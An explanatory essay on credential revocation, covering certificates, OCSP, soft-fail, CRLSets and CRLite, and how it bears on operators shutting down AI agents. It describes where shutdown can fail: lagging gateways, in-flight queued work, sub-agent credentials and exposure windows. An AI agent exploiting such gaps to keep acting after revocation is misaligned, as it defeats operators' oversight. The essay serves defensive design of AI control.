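# Why revoking delegated authority is hard and what that means for shutting down AI agents

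## Delegated authority and what it takes to withdraw it

Delegated authority is the power to act on someone else's behalf. For example, a company might give a buyer a purchasing card, or a person might let a calendar app read their appointments. On a computer network, the person or program given this power proves it with a credential, which is data that shows another system what its holder is allowed to do. Revocation means declaring a credential invalid before it expires. Engineers have tried to do this reliably since the early years of the web, with mixed results, and much of what they learned applies to AI agents.

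Here, an AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model's output triggers an action on another system, and the result goes back into the model. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and wants to be able to stop it. Operators usually control the machine that runs the loop, but they rarely control the code host, bank or mail provider on which the agent acts. Those systems keep accepting the agent's credentials until they receive new information. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which writes standards for online login, called revocation "largely unsolved" where agents pass authority on to other agents. This problem is separate from corrigibility, which is whether an AI system accepts correction, because even an agent that accepts being shut down can leave valid credentials behind.

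### Issuers, holders and verifiers

The *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025), from the web standards consortium W3C, distinguishes the issuer, which creates a credential, from the holder, which possesses it and can show it to others. For example, a university issues a degree and the graduate holds it. The verifier is the system that receives the credential and decides whether to accept it. The 2024 edition gives the example of an employer's computer system that checks a degree before the employer decides whether to hire.

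An employer can accept a graduate's degree without calling the university, because the graduate brings a diploma that the university has signed. But if the university later finds out that somebody else wrote the thesis, the graduate still has the signed diploma, and an employer who relies on it alone won't learn of the problem.

Certificates apply the same arrangement to websites. A certificate is a signed statement that binds a name, such as a bank's web address, to a cryptographic key until an expiry date. When a customer opens the bank's site, the bank's server (the holder) sends its certificate, and the customer's browser (the verifier) checks the signature of the issuer, a company known as a certificate authority. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet standard for certificates, notes that certificates can travel over untrusted connections and sit in unsecured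 storage because the browser can check the signature and date by itself. It also gives reasons to revoke a certificate before it expires. The name may change, an employee may leave, or someone may have stolen the private key, the secret that belongs with the certificate. A thief with that key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, as *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) warns.

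An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that lets software use a service on someone's behalf. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the standard behind most such tokens, gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to print photos she stores on another site. Without tokens, she would give the printing service her password. It could then do anything on the photo site that she can, and she could shut it out only by changing the password, which would also shut out every other service that had it. With a token, she approves the request at a server the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a separate credential with its own scope and lifetime. Access tokens were therefore designed partly to solve a revocation problem. An agent typically gets this kind of credential when a user connects it to email or a bank account.

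### Why withdrawing is harder than granting

Granting authority involves only the issuer and the holder. A verifier doesn't need to know that the credential exists until somebody presents it.

Withdrawing delegated authority requires changing the information wherever the credential is checked. There may be thousands of these places, run by other people. Asking the holder to give the credential back achieves little, because a credential is data and the holder may have copies. The signature on a revoked credential also stays mathematically correct. As API Evangelist (2026), a site about the interfaces between programs, puts it, "you cannot un-sign bytes that are already in the wild."

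Either the issuer tells every verifier about a revocation, or every verifier asks the issuer. To tell them, the issuer has to know who they are, which for a website's certificate means every browser in the world. If verifiers ask, they learn of a revocation quickly, but each request has to wait for an answer, and an outage at the issuer can block requests everywhere. Designers who want to avoid both problems let verifiers reuse an old answer for a while. An access token's format largely determines which of these options is possible. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) says that invalidation "takes place immediately" and, in the next sentence, that some servers may in practice know about it while others do not. Both can be true, because the issuer's own record changes at once but the copies elsewhere do not.

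The division of labour also creates an incentive problem. On the web, site owners have to request a revocation, certificate authorities have to distribute it and browsers have to fetch it. If any of them fails to do so, users are left exposed. Liu, Tome and colleagues described how site administrators argued that they needn't revoke certificates because browsers rarely checked, while browser makers argued that they needn't check because administrators rarely revoked.

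### The stages of a revocation

A revocation that works passes through six stages, in this order:

1. **Notice.** A person or a monitoring program finds a reason to withdraw the authority, such as a leaked key or an agent that has begun deleting the wrong files.
2. **Decide.** Someone with the standing to do so settles that the credential must go.
3. **Record.** The issuer marks the credential as revoked in its own database.
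4. **Distribute.** The news travels to the verifiers, or sits where they can fetch it. The time between the record and the news reaching a given verifier is the propagation delay.
5. **Check.** A verifier that receives the credential compares it with the latest status information it has.
6. **Enforce.** The verifier refuses the request, and the action doesn't happen.

The early stages depend on people, so they can be slow. Researchers at Northeastern University studied how site owners responded to Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed private keys across the web in 2014. They observed that certificate owners and the software that checks certificates update their revocation information over hours or days, while computers otherwise work in seconds or minutes.

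The later stages are easy to confuse because an operator often sees a single confirmation and assumes it covers them all. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether such a confirmation means that revocation has taken effect. The researchers used 16 cloud machines, with two receivers that each forwarded revocation notices to four gateways. A gateway is a checkpoint between an agent and its tools, so it does the verifier's job. The researchers then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, but its gateways kept letting calls through. Of the 225 test calls, 112 went to those four gateways, and all 112 were allowed and wrote a file or a database row. The result was the same in each of 30 rounds and on a second set of machines. Once the researchers restored the link, the gateways refused every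 call.

The proportion was about half because the isolated receiver served half the gateways, so it shouldn't be read as a failure rate. The experiment didn't measure how often such a link breaks in practice. The paper also gives a short logical proof that records that stop when the receivers store the notice can't establish that a revocation is complete. Two runs can have identical records up to that point. In one run, every gateway then gets the notice, but in the other run, one gateway doesn't, and a forbidden call succeeds. Anyone who sees only those records must give the same verdict on both runs, so a verdict of "complete" will be wrong for one of them. To justify that verdict, the operator needs evidence from the gateways and from the systems on which the agent acts, or else a strong guarantee, such as gateways that refuse all calls when they lose contact.

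Liu, Yu and Zhang also ran a live agent, built on the small model GPT-4.1 mini, through ten file and database tasks and revoked its access after its first call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and all of them failed. When it reached the receivers but not the gateways, the agent made 344 further calls across 20 runs, all of which went through, producing 145 changes. GPT-4.1 mini is weak by the standards of late 2026, but the fault lay outside the model, and the gateways would have let a stronger model's calls through too.

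### Four acts of shutting down

Shutting down an agent takes at least four separate actions, and an operator can finish any one of them without having done the others.

Stopping the process ends the loop, so the model triggers no new actions from that machine. In-flight work, meaning tasks, queued messages and scheduled jobs that began earlier, can still take effect. Stopping the process can even start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent; the operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent.

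Revoking a credential makes verifiers refuse one token, certificate or key, once the revocation has reached them. Removing a permission changes the underlying record of what the agent may do, for instance by deleting its account or taking it off a list of approved users. Operators need to do both. An agent that loses its token but keeps its permission may obtain a new token. If operators remove only the permission, a verifier that reads only the token will keep honouring the old permission. API Evangelist notes that such a token can stay valid until it expires, even after an administrator has disabled the account. South makes a similar distinction between revocation, which ends an agent's current session, and de-provisioning, which removes its identity and everything attached to it from all systems.

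Undoing effects means putting things back as they were. An operator can restore a deleted file from a backup, but can't take back an email that someone has already read. *Safe AI Evaluation* notes that shutting down an agent can't necessarily reverse changes it has made to another organisation's system or retrieve information it has sent out.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents a constructed case that shows how partial success can mislead. A controller receives confirmation that a task has been cancelled, revokes the token that started it, and sees the local process exit. All three observations are correct, but a queue elsewhere had already accepted a message from the agent, and a remote worker picks it up and completes the action. The paper proposes that each service install a barrier at the point where actions take effect and account for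 whatever got through before it. According to the paper, even this only gives assurance about future actions under the withdrawn authority and does not reverse past ones.

Revocation also has a legal meaning. At common law, a principal ends an agency relationship by revoking the agent's authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) builds on this to propose a contractual "kill switch", in which revocation also invalidates the credentials of sub-agents along the chain. Such a contract could settle the legal standing of anything the agent does afterwards, but it would not inform a verifier of the revocation, so the technical stages would still be necessary.

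### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time after the decision to revoke a credential when it still works somewhere. Its maximum length is easy to calculate when verifiers refresh their information on a schedule.

Let P be the time from the decision until the issuer has published the new status, and let C be the interval at which a verifier fetches a fresh copy. In the worst case, the verifier fetched its copy a moment before publication. It then works from the old copy for almost the whole of C before it fetches again. So:

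window ≤ P + C

If publishing the revocation takes ten minutes and verifiers refresh hourly, the credential can keep working for up to 70 minutes. A single verifier with a randomly timed refresh lags by half the refresh interval on average, but an operator who wants the agent fully stopped has to wait for the slowest verifier. With nine verifiers refreshing independently, the slowest lags by nine tenths of the interval on average, so it is sensible to plan for the worst case.

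The same arithmetic applies to published lists of revoked certificates. Cooper explained that a revocation reported today may not reliably reach verifiers until the next scheduled list, which could be an hour, a day or a week away. Almost all of this delay is in P if verifiers fetch each new list as soon as it appears.

The formula assumes that the verifier fetches the new status and acts on it. Some verifiers never check, and others accept the credential when the check can't be completed, a policy called soft-fail. In those cases only expiry closes the window, and its length is L, the remaining life of the credential. Expiry also limits the window when verifiers do check, so a token with five minutes left can be misused for at most five minutes, even if the revocation takes longer to reach them.

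How much can happen in that time depends on speed:

actions ≤ rate × window

In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) worked out what this delay means for agents. A person making about one request a second can make 60 in a sixty-second window. A program can make 6,000 at 100 calls a second, and 600,000 at 10,000 a second, a rate Parakhin associates with large cloud services. These figures come from arithmetic and simulation, and few agents built on language models sustain such rates on their own. But the rate has to include everything that uses the same authority, and ten sub-agents working in parallel can make ten times as many requests as one. A delay that nobody minded when an employee held the credential can therefore matter a good deal when an agent holds it.

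Parakhin proposes limiting the number of uses instead of the time. If a credential allows 50 operations before its holder must go back to the issuer, at most 50 can follow a revocation, however fast the agent works. Either way, the limit bounds the number of actions but not the damage, since 50 payments may do much more harm than 6,000 searches.

### A running example

Consider a small software company that deploys a coding agent. The company is the operator. Its agent has:

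- a repository token, which lets it read and change the company's code on a hosting service;
- a cloud role, a named set of permissions at a cloud provider, which lets it start and configure servers;
- access to a mailbox, where it reads bug reports and answers customers;
- a payment permission, with which it buys software services up to a monthly limit;
- two sub-agents, one that writes and runs tests and one that updates the software packages on which the company's code depends.

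The sub-agents work with derived credentials, which the main agent obtained for them by using its own.

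## Certificate checks that let a connection through when they fail

Outsiders can't watch a code host check its customers' tokens on its own servers, but researchers can run browsers themselves and use test websites to see exactly what each one does with a revoked certificate. They have found that the check often fails even when the issuer has recorded and published the revocation correctly.

### From published lists to single queries

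When a customer opens a bank's site, the bank's server usually sends a chain of certificates. The leaf certificate names the bank. An intermediate certificate vouches for the key that signed the leaf, and a chain may contain several intermediates. The chain ends at a root certificate, which came with the browser or the operating system. The browser should check the signature and dates on each certificate, and whether the issuer has revoked any of them. The revocation check doesn't cover the root, which software makers can withdraw only by removing it from their products.

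The older way to check uses a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file in which a certificate authority lists the serial numbers of the certificates it has revoked, with the time and sometimes the reason. Each certificate contains the web address of the list that covers it. The browser downloads the list, verifies its signature and looks for the certificate's serial number. If the number is there, the browser should refuse the connection. Otherwise it can go ahead. The browser can reuse the list until it expires.

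To check one certificate this way, a browser has to download the whole list, which can be very long. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which dates from 1999, replaces the download with a query. *RFC 6960* (Santesson, 2013), a revision of the standard, describes its purpose as determining a certificate's status "without requiring CRLs". The browser sends the certificate's serial number to the certificate authority's server, called a responder. The responder returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", usually with a date until which the browser can reuse it. "Good" means only that the authority hasn't revoked the certificate, so the browser still has to check the expiry date. "Unknown" means the responder has no information about the certificate.

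Even a successful query delays the page until the answer arrives and tells the certificate authority which site someone at a particular internet address is visiting. The delay shrank over time, but the privacy problem remained. In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), on his blog ImperialViolet, Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, put the median time for a successful query at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second. *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, by Chung, Lok and colleagues, cites a median of only 20 milliseconds from 2016, by which time most answers came from delivery networks that keep copies close to users.

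### When no answer comes

Sometimes the browser can't get an answer. The certificate standard then labels the status "undetermined" but, as Liu and colleagues pointed out, doesn't specify what the browser should do next. The browser can soft-fail and accept the certificate anyway, or hard-fail and refuse it. According to ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), "everyone" did soft-fail at the time.

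One reason browsers let these connections through was that many hotel Wi-Fi networks have a captive portal, which blocks the rest of the internet until the guest signs in. The sign-in page often has its own certificate, which the browser should check, but the network is still blocking the responder. A hard-fail browser would refuse to show the page, so the guest could never sign in and the check could never succeed.

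Responders also broke down. Browsers had been slow to adopt OCSP, with Internet Explorer turning it on by default only in 2006 and Apple in 2011 (Ristić, 2025, *The Slow Death of OCSP*). Certificate authorities got used to receiving little traffic and didn't invest much in their responders, so performance problems were common when traffic increased. Some authorities were also slow to update their responders with newly issued certificates, so a site with a valid new certificate could fail a strict check.

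Chung and colleagues later measured the reliability of 536 responders by sending them hourly queries from six places around the world from April to September 2018. More than a third of the responders had at least one outage, typically lasting a few hours. On 25 April, responders belonging to the authority Comodo failed for two hours when queried from Oregon, Sydney and Seoul. That left about 163,000 of the million most popular websites without a status answer in those places. Hard-fail browsers there couldn't have opened any of these sites unless they had an earlier answer stored.

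Users would probably have blamed the browser for pages that failed to load. Liu and colleagues explained that a strict browser appears broken if a less strict competitor loads the same page, and that browser makers didn't want their reputation for reliability to depend on dozens of certificate authorities. Langley also worried that hard-fail would make responders attractive targets, because overloading one would take down many sites at once. Liu and colleagues thought these problems were manageable, because delivery networks could spread the load and broken pages might lead customers to pressure unreliable authorities.

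Some arithmetic shows why soft-fail looks sensible on an ordinary day. Let q be the chance that a check gets no answer, and let r be the share of certificates in use that are revoked. Then, for each connection:

chance that soft-fail accepts a revoked certificate = r × q

chance that hard-fail refuses a valid one = (1 − r) × q

Liu and colleagues found that less than 1% of the certificates that websites were still serving had been revoked. At 1%, hard-fail would block 99 legitimate sites for every revoked certificate it stopped that soft-fail would have let through. This ratio assumes that checks fail equally often for valid and revoked certificates, which isn't true during an attack.

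### Langley's argument and the replies to it

On his blog ImperialViolet, Langley compared soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". He argued that an attacker with a stolen certificate and its key must also intercept the victim's traffic, so that the browser connects to the attacker's server instead of the real one. Usually this means being nearby, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi access point, or controlling a whole country's connections, as a government might. An attacker in either position can also block the query to the responder, so q, as defined above, is close to 1 in exactly the cases where the check matters.

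Some attackers can intercept traffic to a website but not the query to the responder, perhaps because they are close to the site's servers or have hijacked the system that translates its name into an internet address. ImperialViolet argued that soft-fail doesn't help much here either, because a "good" answer issued before the revocation stays valid for days, often longer than the hijacking lasts. An attacker who controls a site may also be able to get new certificates for it, since authorities verify ownership by checking for control of the site. Revoking the old certificate doesn't affect the new ones.

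GRC, a small security company that ran a public test page with a revoked certificate, disagreed. GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* accepted that a well-placed attacker can defeat soft-fail, but pointed out that not every attacker can get into that position. It also reported that GRC's staff had used Firefox's optional hard-fail setting since it first appeared and had "never experienced even one problem". This is evidence against the claim that hard-fail is unworkable, but one company's experience can't show how often hard-fail would have locked out hundreds of millions of users on all kinds of networks.

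GRC also argued that a browser might download a CRL on a safe network and still have it later on a dangerous one. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* agreed that stored lists could protect people in this way, and noted that over 4% of valid certificates at the time could be revoked only through a CRL. But this protection depended a good deal on luck. For most other certificates, browsers used OCSP and never downloaded the list. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014), Langley added that the Windows software for checking certificates fetched a whole list only after it had stored 50 OCSP answers from the same authority. Even then, the authority might have split its list and put the relevant entry in another part.

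Langley's argument is more convincing for web browsing. GRC is right that some attackers can't block the status check, but few of those can intercept a connection. Liu and colleagues agreed that soft-fail lets an attacker switch off the check but, unlike Langley, concluded that browsers should hard-fail.

Langley made an exception for signed programs and documents, where he thought soft-fail checks were worth having. A thief with a stolen signing key can email somebody a malicious program without intercepting any traffic. To defeat a soft-fail check, the thief would also have to intercept traffic between the victim and the responder, which is much harder.

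An AI agent's credentials are closer to this exception than to the browser case. When the coding agent presents its repository token, the code host checks it over a link between its own servers and the issuer's. The agent normally has no access to that link, so even a soft-fail check will stop a revoked token most of the time. The bigger risk is an ordinary outage combined with many calls. If 1% of checks get no answer, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of 100 calls gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real outages cluster, so an agent with a revoked token may get no calls through for weeks and then all of them for two hours. Liu, Yu and Zhang's isolated gateways behaved this way without an attacker.

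### What browsers did in 2015

Liu and colleagues tested the whole system, from website owners to browsers. They started with 74 full scans of the IPv4 address space, made between October 2013 and March 2015. The scans yielded about 5 million leaf certificates that had been valid at some point. The researchers downloaded the CRLs for these certificates every day for six months.

Issuers had revoked more than 8% of unexpired certificates. Most of these revocations followed Heartbleed, but the share was already over 1% before it. Some sites kept serving revoked certificates, presumably because administrators had forgotten to replace them on every machine. And 4,384 certificates, or 0.09%, contained no usable address for either a CRL or a responder, so browsers couldn't learn from the issuer that they had been revoked.

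For the browser tests, the researchers created their own root certificate and installed it on each test machine so they could issue and revoke certificates freely. They built 244 test cases that varied the length of the chain, which certificate in it was revoked, and whether its status came from a CRL or a responder. In some cases the status server was missing, unresponsive or returning errors. They ran the tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system, all with default settings.

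No browser passed every test. For ordinary certificates, Firefox queried the responder about the leaf but didn't check the intermediates, and it ignored CRLs. Chrome on a Mac checked nothing unless the site had an "extended validation" certificate, for which the authority investigates the owner more thoroughly. None of the mobile browsers checked any certificates, probably to save data and battery power.

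Internet Explorer was the only browser that didn't assume a leaf certificate was valid when its status was unavailable, and only in some versions. In the usual case of a leaf below an intermediate, version 11 refused the connection, version 10 asked the user whether to continue, and versions 7 to 9 accepted the certificate. Version 11 still allowed the connection if the missing status belonged to an intermediate further up the chain. Several browsers, including Safari and Internet Explorer, also accepted a certificate when the responder was working but answered "unknown" instead of "good".

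These results are for the browsers of 2015, and Internet Explorer has since disappeared from ordinary use. All these browsers displayed a secure connection whether they had checked the certificate fully, partly or not at all, so users could tell little about how well it had been checked.

### Stapling and Must-Staple

OCSP stapling lets a browser check a certificate without contacting the responder. The website's server regularly fetches the status answer for its own certificate and sends it to each visitor along with the certificate. The server can't forge the answer, because the certificate authority has signed it. This avoids the delay of a separate query, and the authority doesn't learn who is visiting. Stapling also works behind a captive portal, provided that the portal's own server can reach the responder.

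Stapling alone doesn't get rid of soft-fail, because a thief's server can leave out the status answer and the browser will still accept the certificate. Must-Staple was meant to close this gap. It is a marker inside the certificate that tells the browser to refuse the connection unless a valid status answer comes with it. The thief can't remove the marker without breaking the authority's signature. The thief could still use an old "good" answer until it expired, often about a week later, but after that the stolen certificate would be useless. Hard-fail would also apply only to sites whose owners had asked for it. GRC's *Security Certificate Revocation Awareness* called this "the best imperfect system possible" and predicted that the industry would adopt it within a few years.

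Few certificates carried the Must-Staple marker, and most browsers didn't enforce it. In April 2018, two and a half years after the marker became a standard, Chung and colleagues found it in 29,709 of about 113 million valid certificates, or roughly 0.02%. They set up a site with a Must-Staple certificate, left out the status answer, and visited it with the major browsers. Only Firefox refused to connect, except on the iPhone. The other browsers accepted the certificate without sending a query of their own. All the browsers did request a stapled answer, which was a small improvement on 2015. That year, Liu and colleagues had found Android browsers that requested the answer and then ignored it, even if it reported a revocation.

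The server software also had problems. Chung and colleagues tested Apache and Nginx, two of the most popular web servers, and neither fetched the status answer before the first visitor arrived. Apache made that visitor wait. Nginx sent the certificate without an answer, so a browser that enforced Must-Staple would have rejected a legitimate site. Apache also discarded its stored answer if the responder failed to reply, even when that answer was valid for several more days. A short outage at the responder could therefore cause an avoidable outage at the website.

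Chrome's developers knew about such faults. A user posting as osiris... (2016), in *Feature request*, asked on a mailing list why Chrome didn't support Must-Staple. Ryan Sleevi, a Chrome developer, replied that most servers would send bad answers to some visitors, and that many visitors' computers had the wrong time, which could make a valid answer look expired. He worried that more false alarms would teach people to ignore warnings. The user objected that site owners should be allowed to weigh this risk, since they requested the marker. Sleevi answered that an owner had no easy way to find out that visitors were being turned away. The developers later closed the request as "Won't Fix".

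Site owners weren't keen either. In *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025*, an account of the protocol's decline, security researcher Helme points out that Must-Staple makes a site's availability depend on a responder that its owner doesn't control. The owner would suffer from any outage but benefit only if somebody stole the key. Browser makers were also waiting for better servers, and there was little reason to improve the servers while almost no browser enforced Must-Staple.

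### The retreat from OCSP

Chrome was the first big browser to stop relying on online checks. Langley announced the plan in February 2012, and Google switched the checks off for most certificates in a version released later that year. Google instead began sending Chrome a short list of important revocations, called a CRLSet, through the normal update system.

The industry's rules changed more slowly. They are set by the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers. Until 2024, they required authorities to run OCSP responders. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) made OCSP optional and CRLs compulsory. Voting closed on 13 July 2023, with 28 authorities in favour and only Certinomis against. Three browser makers voted, Google, Mozilla and Apple, and all supported it.

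The Chrome Root Program, the team that decides which authorities Chrome trusts, explained the proposal in *SC-63*, citing privacy, frequent technical incidents and the high cost of running responders. It also considered relying on Must-Staple instead. In February 2023, about 0.06% of valid certificates had the Must-Staple marker, and around 8% of connections in a test version of Firefox came with a stapled answer. Even universal stapling would have needed dependable responders, which the authorities had struggled to provide for two decades.

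Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues more certificates than any other, then decided to drop OCSP altogether. Its executive director announced the decision in July 2024 in *Intent to End OCSP Service* (Aas, 2024), though Microsoft's rules still required responders until that October. Let's Encrypt also ended support for Must-Staple, which *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* (Aas, 2024) said had "failed to get wide browser support after many years". It shut down its responders on 6 August 2025. At their peak earlier that year, they had handled about 340 billion requests a month.

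Let's Encrypt gave privacy as its main reason for ending OCSP. Aas explained in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that a responder immediately learns which website someone at a given IP address is visiting. Let's Encrypt chose not to keep this information, but it might have kept some by accident or been forced by a government to collect it. Its second reason was that simpler systems are easier to run reliably. Ristić, a critic of OCSP, called the decision sound for a different reason, which was that OCSP "is not making anyone more secure": browsers either didn't check or did so in a way that an attacker could defeat.

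The two reasons support each other. A protocol that reliably stopped the use of stolen certificates might have been worth some loss of privacy, but with soft-fail, users gave up privacy for very little protection. Soft-fail also made the shutdown easier. Aas noted that most software with OCSP would "fail open", his term for soft-fail, and so would keep working without the responders. If browsers had required a response, Let's Encrypt would have had to be far more careful about switching the responders off.

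Some software did depend on the responders. Google's certificate authority, Google Trust Services, had also planned to drop OCSP, but it postponed the change to 1 May 2026 because customers needed more time to adapt (*October 2025*, 2025). Engineers still maintain the protocol for other uses, and Ito, Wilson and colleagues' *RFC 9919* updated its rules for very large systems and for devices with little bandwidth or computing power. Ristić expects it to last longest in private networks, where one party controls both ends of the connection and can insist on a live answer every time. A company that runs its own gateways between an agent and its tools has that control and can choose hard-fail for them, but it can't do so for an outside code host or bank.

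## Cached answers and the cost of distributing revocation lists

Even when a browser reaches the responder, the answer it gets can be several days old. Certificate authorities usually sign their status answers in advance and let delivery networks hand out copies. This is cheap and fast, but nobody checks the certificate's status when the browser asks. When Ristić surveyed several popular authorities in January 2025, all of them signed answers valid for about seven days. Industry rules at the time allowed validity periods from eight hours to ten days.

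*Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an article from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, reproduces an answer from Let's Encrypt that was valid from 13 to 20 March 2022. Published lists go stale in the same way. A list Let's Encrypt issued on 22 April 2026 was valid until 1 May, so a browser that stored it could miss a new revocation for nine days.

### One revocation, hour by hour

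Suppose an authority signs a "good" answer for an online shop's certificate at 09:00 on a Monday, and the answer is valid for seven days. A customer visits at 09:30, and her browser stores the answer. At 10:00 the shop discovers that someone has copied its private key, and the authority revokes the certificate immediately.

The customer's browser does not need to check the certificate's status again until 09:00 the following Monday, so it will accept the stolen certificate for six days and 23 hours after the revocation, even though every check succeeds. A second customer first visits at 11:00. If the authority has signed a new answer and the delivery network has replaced its copy, his browser will refuse the certificate. If the network still has the 09:00 copy, his browser will also accept the certificate until 09:00 the following Monday.

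P is close to zero in this exposure window because the authority acted at once. Almost all the delay comes from C, which is how long a browser relies on its copy. If the answer had been valid for eight hours, the first customer's browser would have had to request a new one at 17:00 that Monday, but it could have waited until Thursday of the following week if the answer had been valid for ten days.

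OCSP has an optional mode that prevents this. The browser puts a random number in its query, and the authority has to sign a new answer containing that number, so a stored answer won't work. Ristić notes that few systems support this mode. The authority would also lose the savings from signing answers in advance, because it would have to sign a separate one for every query.

### The size of the lists

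A browser with a recent copy of every authority's revocation list could check any certificate without a network query, but in 2015 the lists were too big for that to be practical. Liu and colleagues found that half of the lists were under 900 bytes, but those covered very few certificates. The median certificate's list was 51 KB. The largest list, from Apple, was 76 MB and had more than 2.6 million entries. Authorities could split their lists, but the resulting lists could still be large. GoDaddy had 322 lists, and its average certificate still depended on one of more than 1 MB.

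Long lists are also expensive to send. *Clubcards for the WebPKI*, by the Mozilla engineer Schanck, cites an estimate by the delivery network Cloudflare that the revocations after Heartbleed added $400,000 to one authority's monthly bandwidth bill. Mozilla's *CRLite*, an August 2025 post about Firefox's new revocation system, put the total size of the lists at 300 MB, spread across about 3,000 of them. A browser would have to download them all repeatedly to keep a full set up to date.

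A browser maker can send less data by updating less often or by leaving revocations out. Google left most revocations out of the CRLSet, the short list it sends to Chrome. In 2015 it limited the CRLSet to 250 KB, skipped authorities' lists that were too long, and accepted only revocations with certain reason codes or no code. Of the 11.5 million revocations that Liu and colleagues collected, 41,105 (0.35%) ever appeared in a CRLSet. Coverage was somewhat better for the thousand most popular domains, which had 392 revoked certificates, of which 41 appeared.

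The revocations that Google did include usually showed up within a day or two. But Google added nothing for two weeks in late 2014, and it removed hundreds of entries too early, typically about six months before the certificates expired.

Coverage has since risen to about 1%. In August 2025, Mozilla counted roughly 35,000 certificates in a recent CRLSet, out of four million revocations. APNIC reported only 1,081 in April 2026, but a commenter on the programming forum Hacker News ran the same tool on Google's list and got about 64,000. APNIC's lower figure may therefore come from an incomplete download. Even 64,000 would be less than 2% of Mozilla's total of four million.

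This percentage probably understates how much the CRLSet protects people, because many revocations are administrative and don't involve a stolen key. In 2024 Chrome began including certificates that authorities had revoked with the reason "key compromise". On 16 October that year, Schanck found 28,575 such certificates across the web, and the CRLSet published that day held 28,669 entries. Google doesn't publish how it compiles the list, but the similar totals suggest it may well have covered most certificates labelled this way. However, according to Mozilla, about half of all revocations come with no reason, and some of those certificates' owners may not have wanted to draw attention to a security problem. A browser maker that can't tell which revocations matter is safer including all of them, if it can distribute a list that large.

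### Fitting every revocation into a few megabytes

*CRLite* (Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to distribute revocation lists by compressing the data. Mozilla built the system and later redesigned it.

A Mozilla server, the aggregator, first catalogues the unexpired certificates it finds in Certificate Transparency logs, public records of the certificates that authorities have issued. For each certificate it stores a fingerprint of the issuer's key, the serial number and the expiry time. It then downloads the revocation lists, whose addresses Mozilla requires authorities to disclose. An earlier version missed many revocations because some authorities, including Let's Encrypt, published them only through OCSP.

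Next, the aggregator packs the revoked certificates into a filter. The original design used Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. For each revoked certificate, a formula turns its identifying details into several positions in the row, and the aggregator sets the bits there to 1. To look up a certificate, the browser calculates its positions with the same formula. If any of those bits is 0, the certificate isn't in the filter. If they are all 1, the certificate is probably in the filter, but other certificates may have set the same bits.

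A browser can't block websites on the strength of "probably". But the aggregator has a catalogue of nearly every certificate the browser might meet, so it can find the false alarms in advance and put them in a second filter. Suppose there are 1,000 revoked certificates and 100,000 valid ones, and each filter has a 1% chance of wrongly matching a certificate:

- The first filter holds the 1,000 revoked certificates and wrongly matches about 1,000 valid ones.
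- The second holds those 1,000 valid certificates and wrongly matches about 10 revoked ones.
- The third holds those 10 revoked certificates and wrongly matches about 10 of the valid ones in the second filter.
- The fourth holds those 10 valid certificates. On average, only 0.1 errors now remain, and the aggregator can add another filter if there is one.

The browser checks the certificate against the filters in order until one doesn't match. The certificate is valid if that filter is the first or third, and revoked if it is the second or fourth. A certificate that matches all four is valid.

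Firefox now uses a design that Schanck named a clubcard, which needs only two layers. The first is a filter with some false alarms, and the second stores the right result for every certificate that matches the first. The clubcard also handles each issuer's certificates separately, which saves a surprising amount of space. If issuers have revoked a share p of n certificates, and the revocations are scattered at random, a file that identifies them needs about n × H(p) bits, where

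H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

On 31 October 2024, the aggregator counted 903 million valid certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones. Applying n × H(p) to all of them together gives about 8.8 MB. But some issuers revoke far more than others, and an issuer that has revoked nothing adds nothing to the total, so calculating n × H(p) for each issuer and adding the results gives only 6.3 MB. Mozilla's actual file was 7.0 MB, compared with about 15 MB for the Bloom filters. In November the file had shrunk to 6.7 MB, for over 900 million valid and 8 million revoked certificates.

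The formula also shows how a mass revocation could enlarge the file. Schanck considers an issuer with 180 million certificates that has revoked 0.1% of them, which adds about 0.29 MB to the file. If that issuer had to revoke all 14 million certificates it had issued in one week, its part would grow to 10.6 MB, more than the whole file today. If the file also grouped certificates by expiry date, that part would be only about 0.27 MB, because the affected certificates would expire at about the same time and a group in which every certificate is revoked takes up almost no space. The worst case would then be revoking only half of the affected certificates, which would bring the issuer's part to about 2.2 MB. Mozilla hadn't deployed this grouping by the time of the paper, and Ristić thought it was still unclear whether any browser's system could cope with revocations on that scale.

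### How updates reach the browser

Between full snapshots, Firefox downloads small updates that contain only new revocations. It looks up each certificate in the snapshot and in every update since. In late 2024 Mozilla published an update every six hours. Browsers downloaded about 54 kB each time, though the updates averaged 26.8 kB with a compression method that Firefox didn't yet support.

Each file takes about 10 microseconds to search, so Mozilla limits how many a browser has to keep. Schanck calculated how less frequent updates and snapshots would change the daily download, using the smaller update size:

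| Time between updates | Time between snapshots | Average download per day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 20 days | 493 kB |
| 12 hours | 45 days | 279 kB |
| 24 hours | 90 days | 193 kB |
| 48 hours | 180 days | 150 kB |

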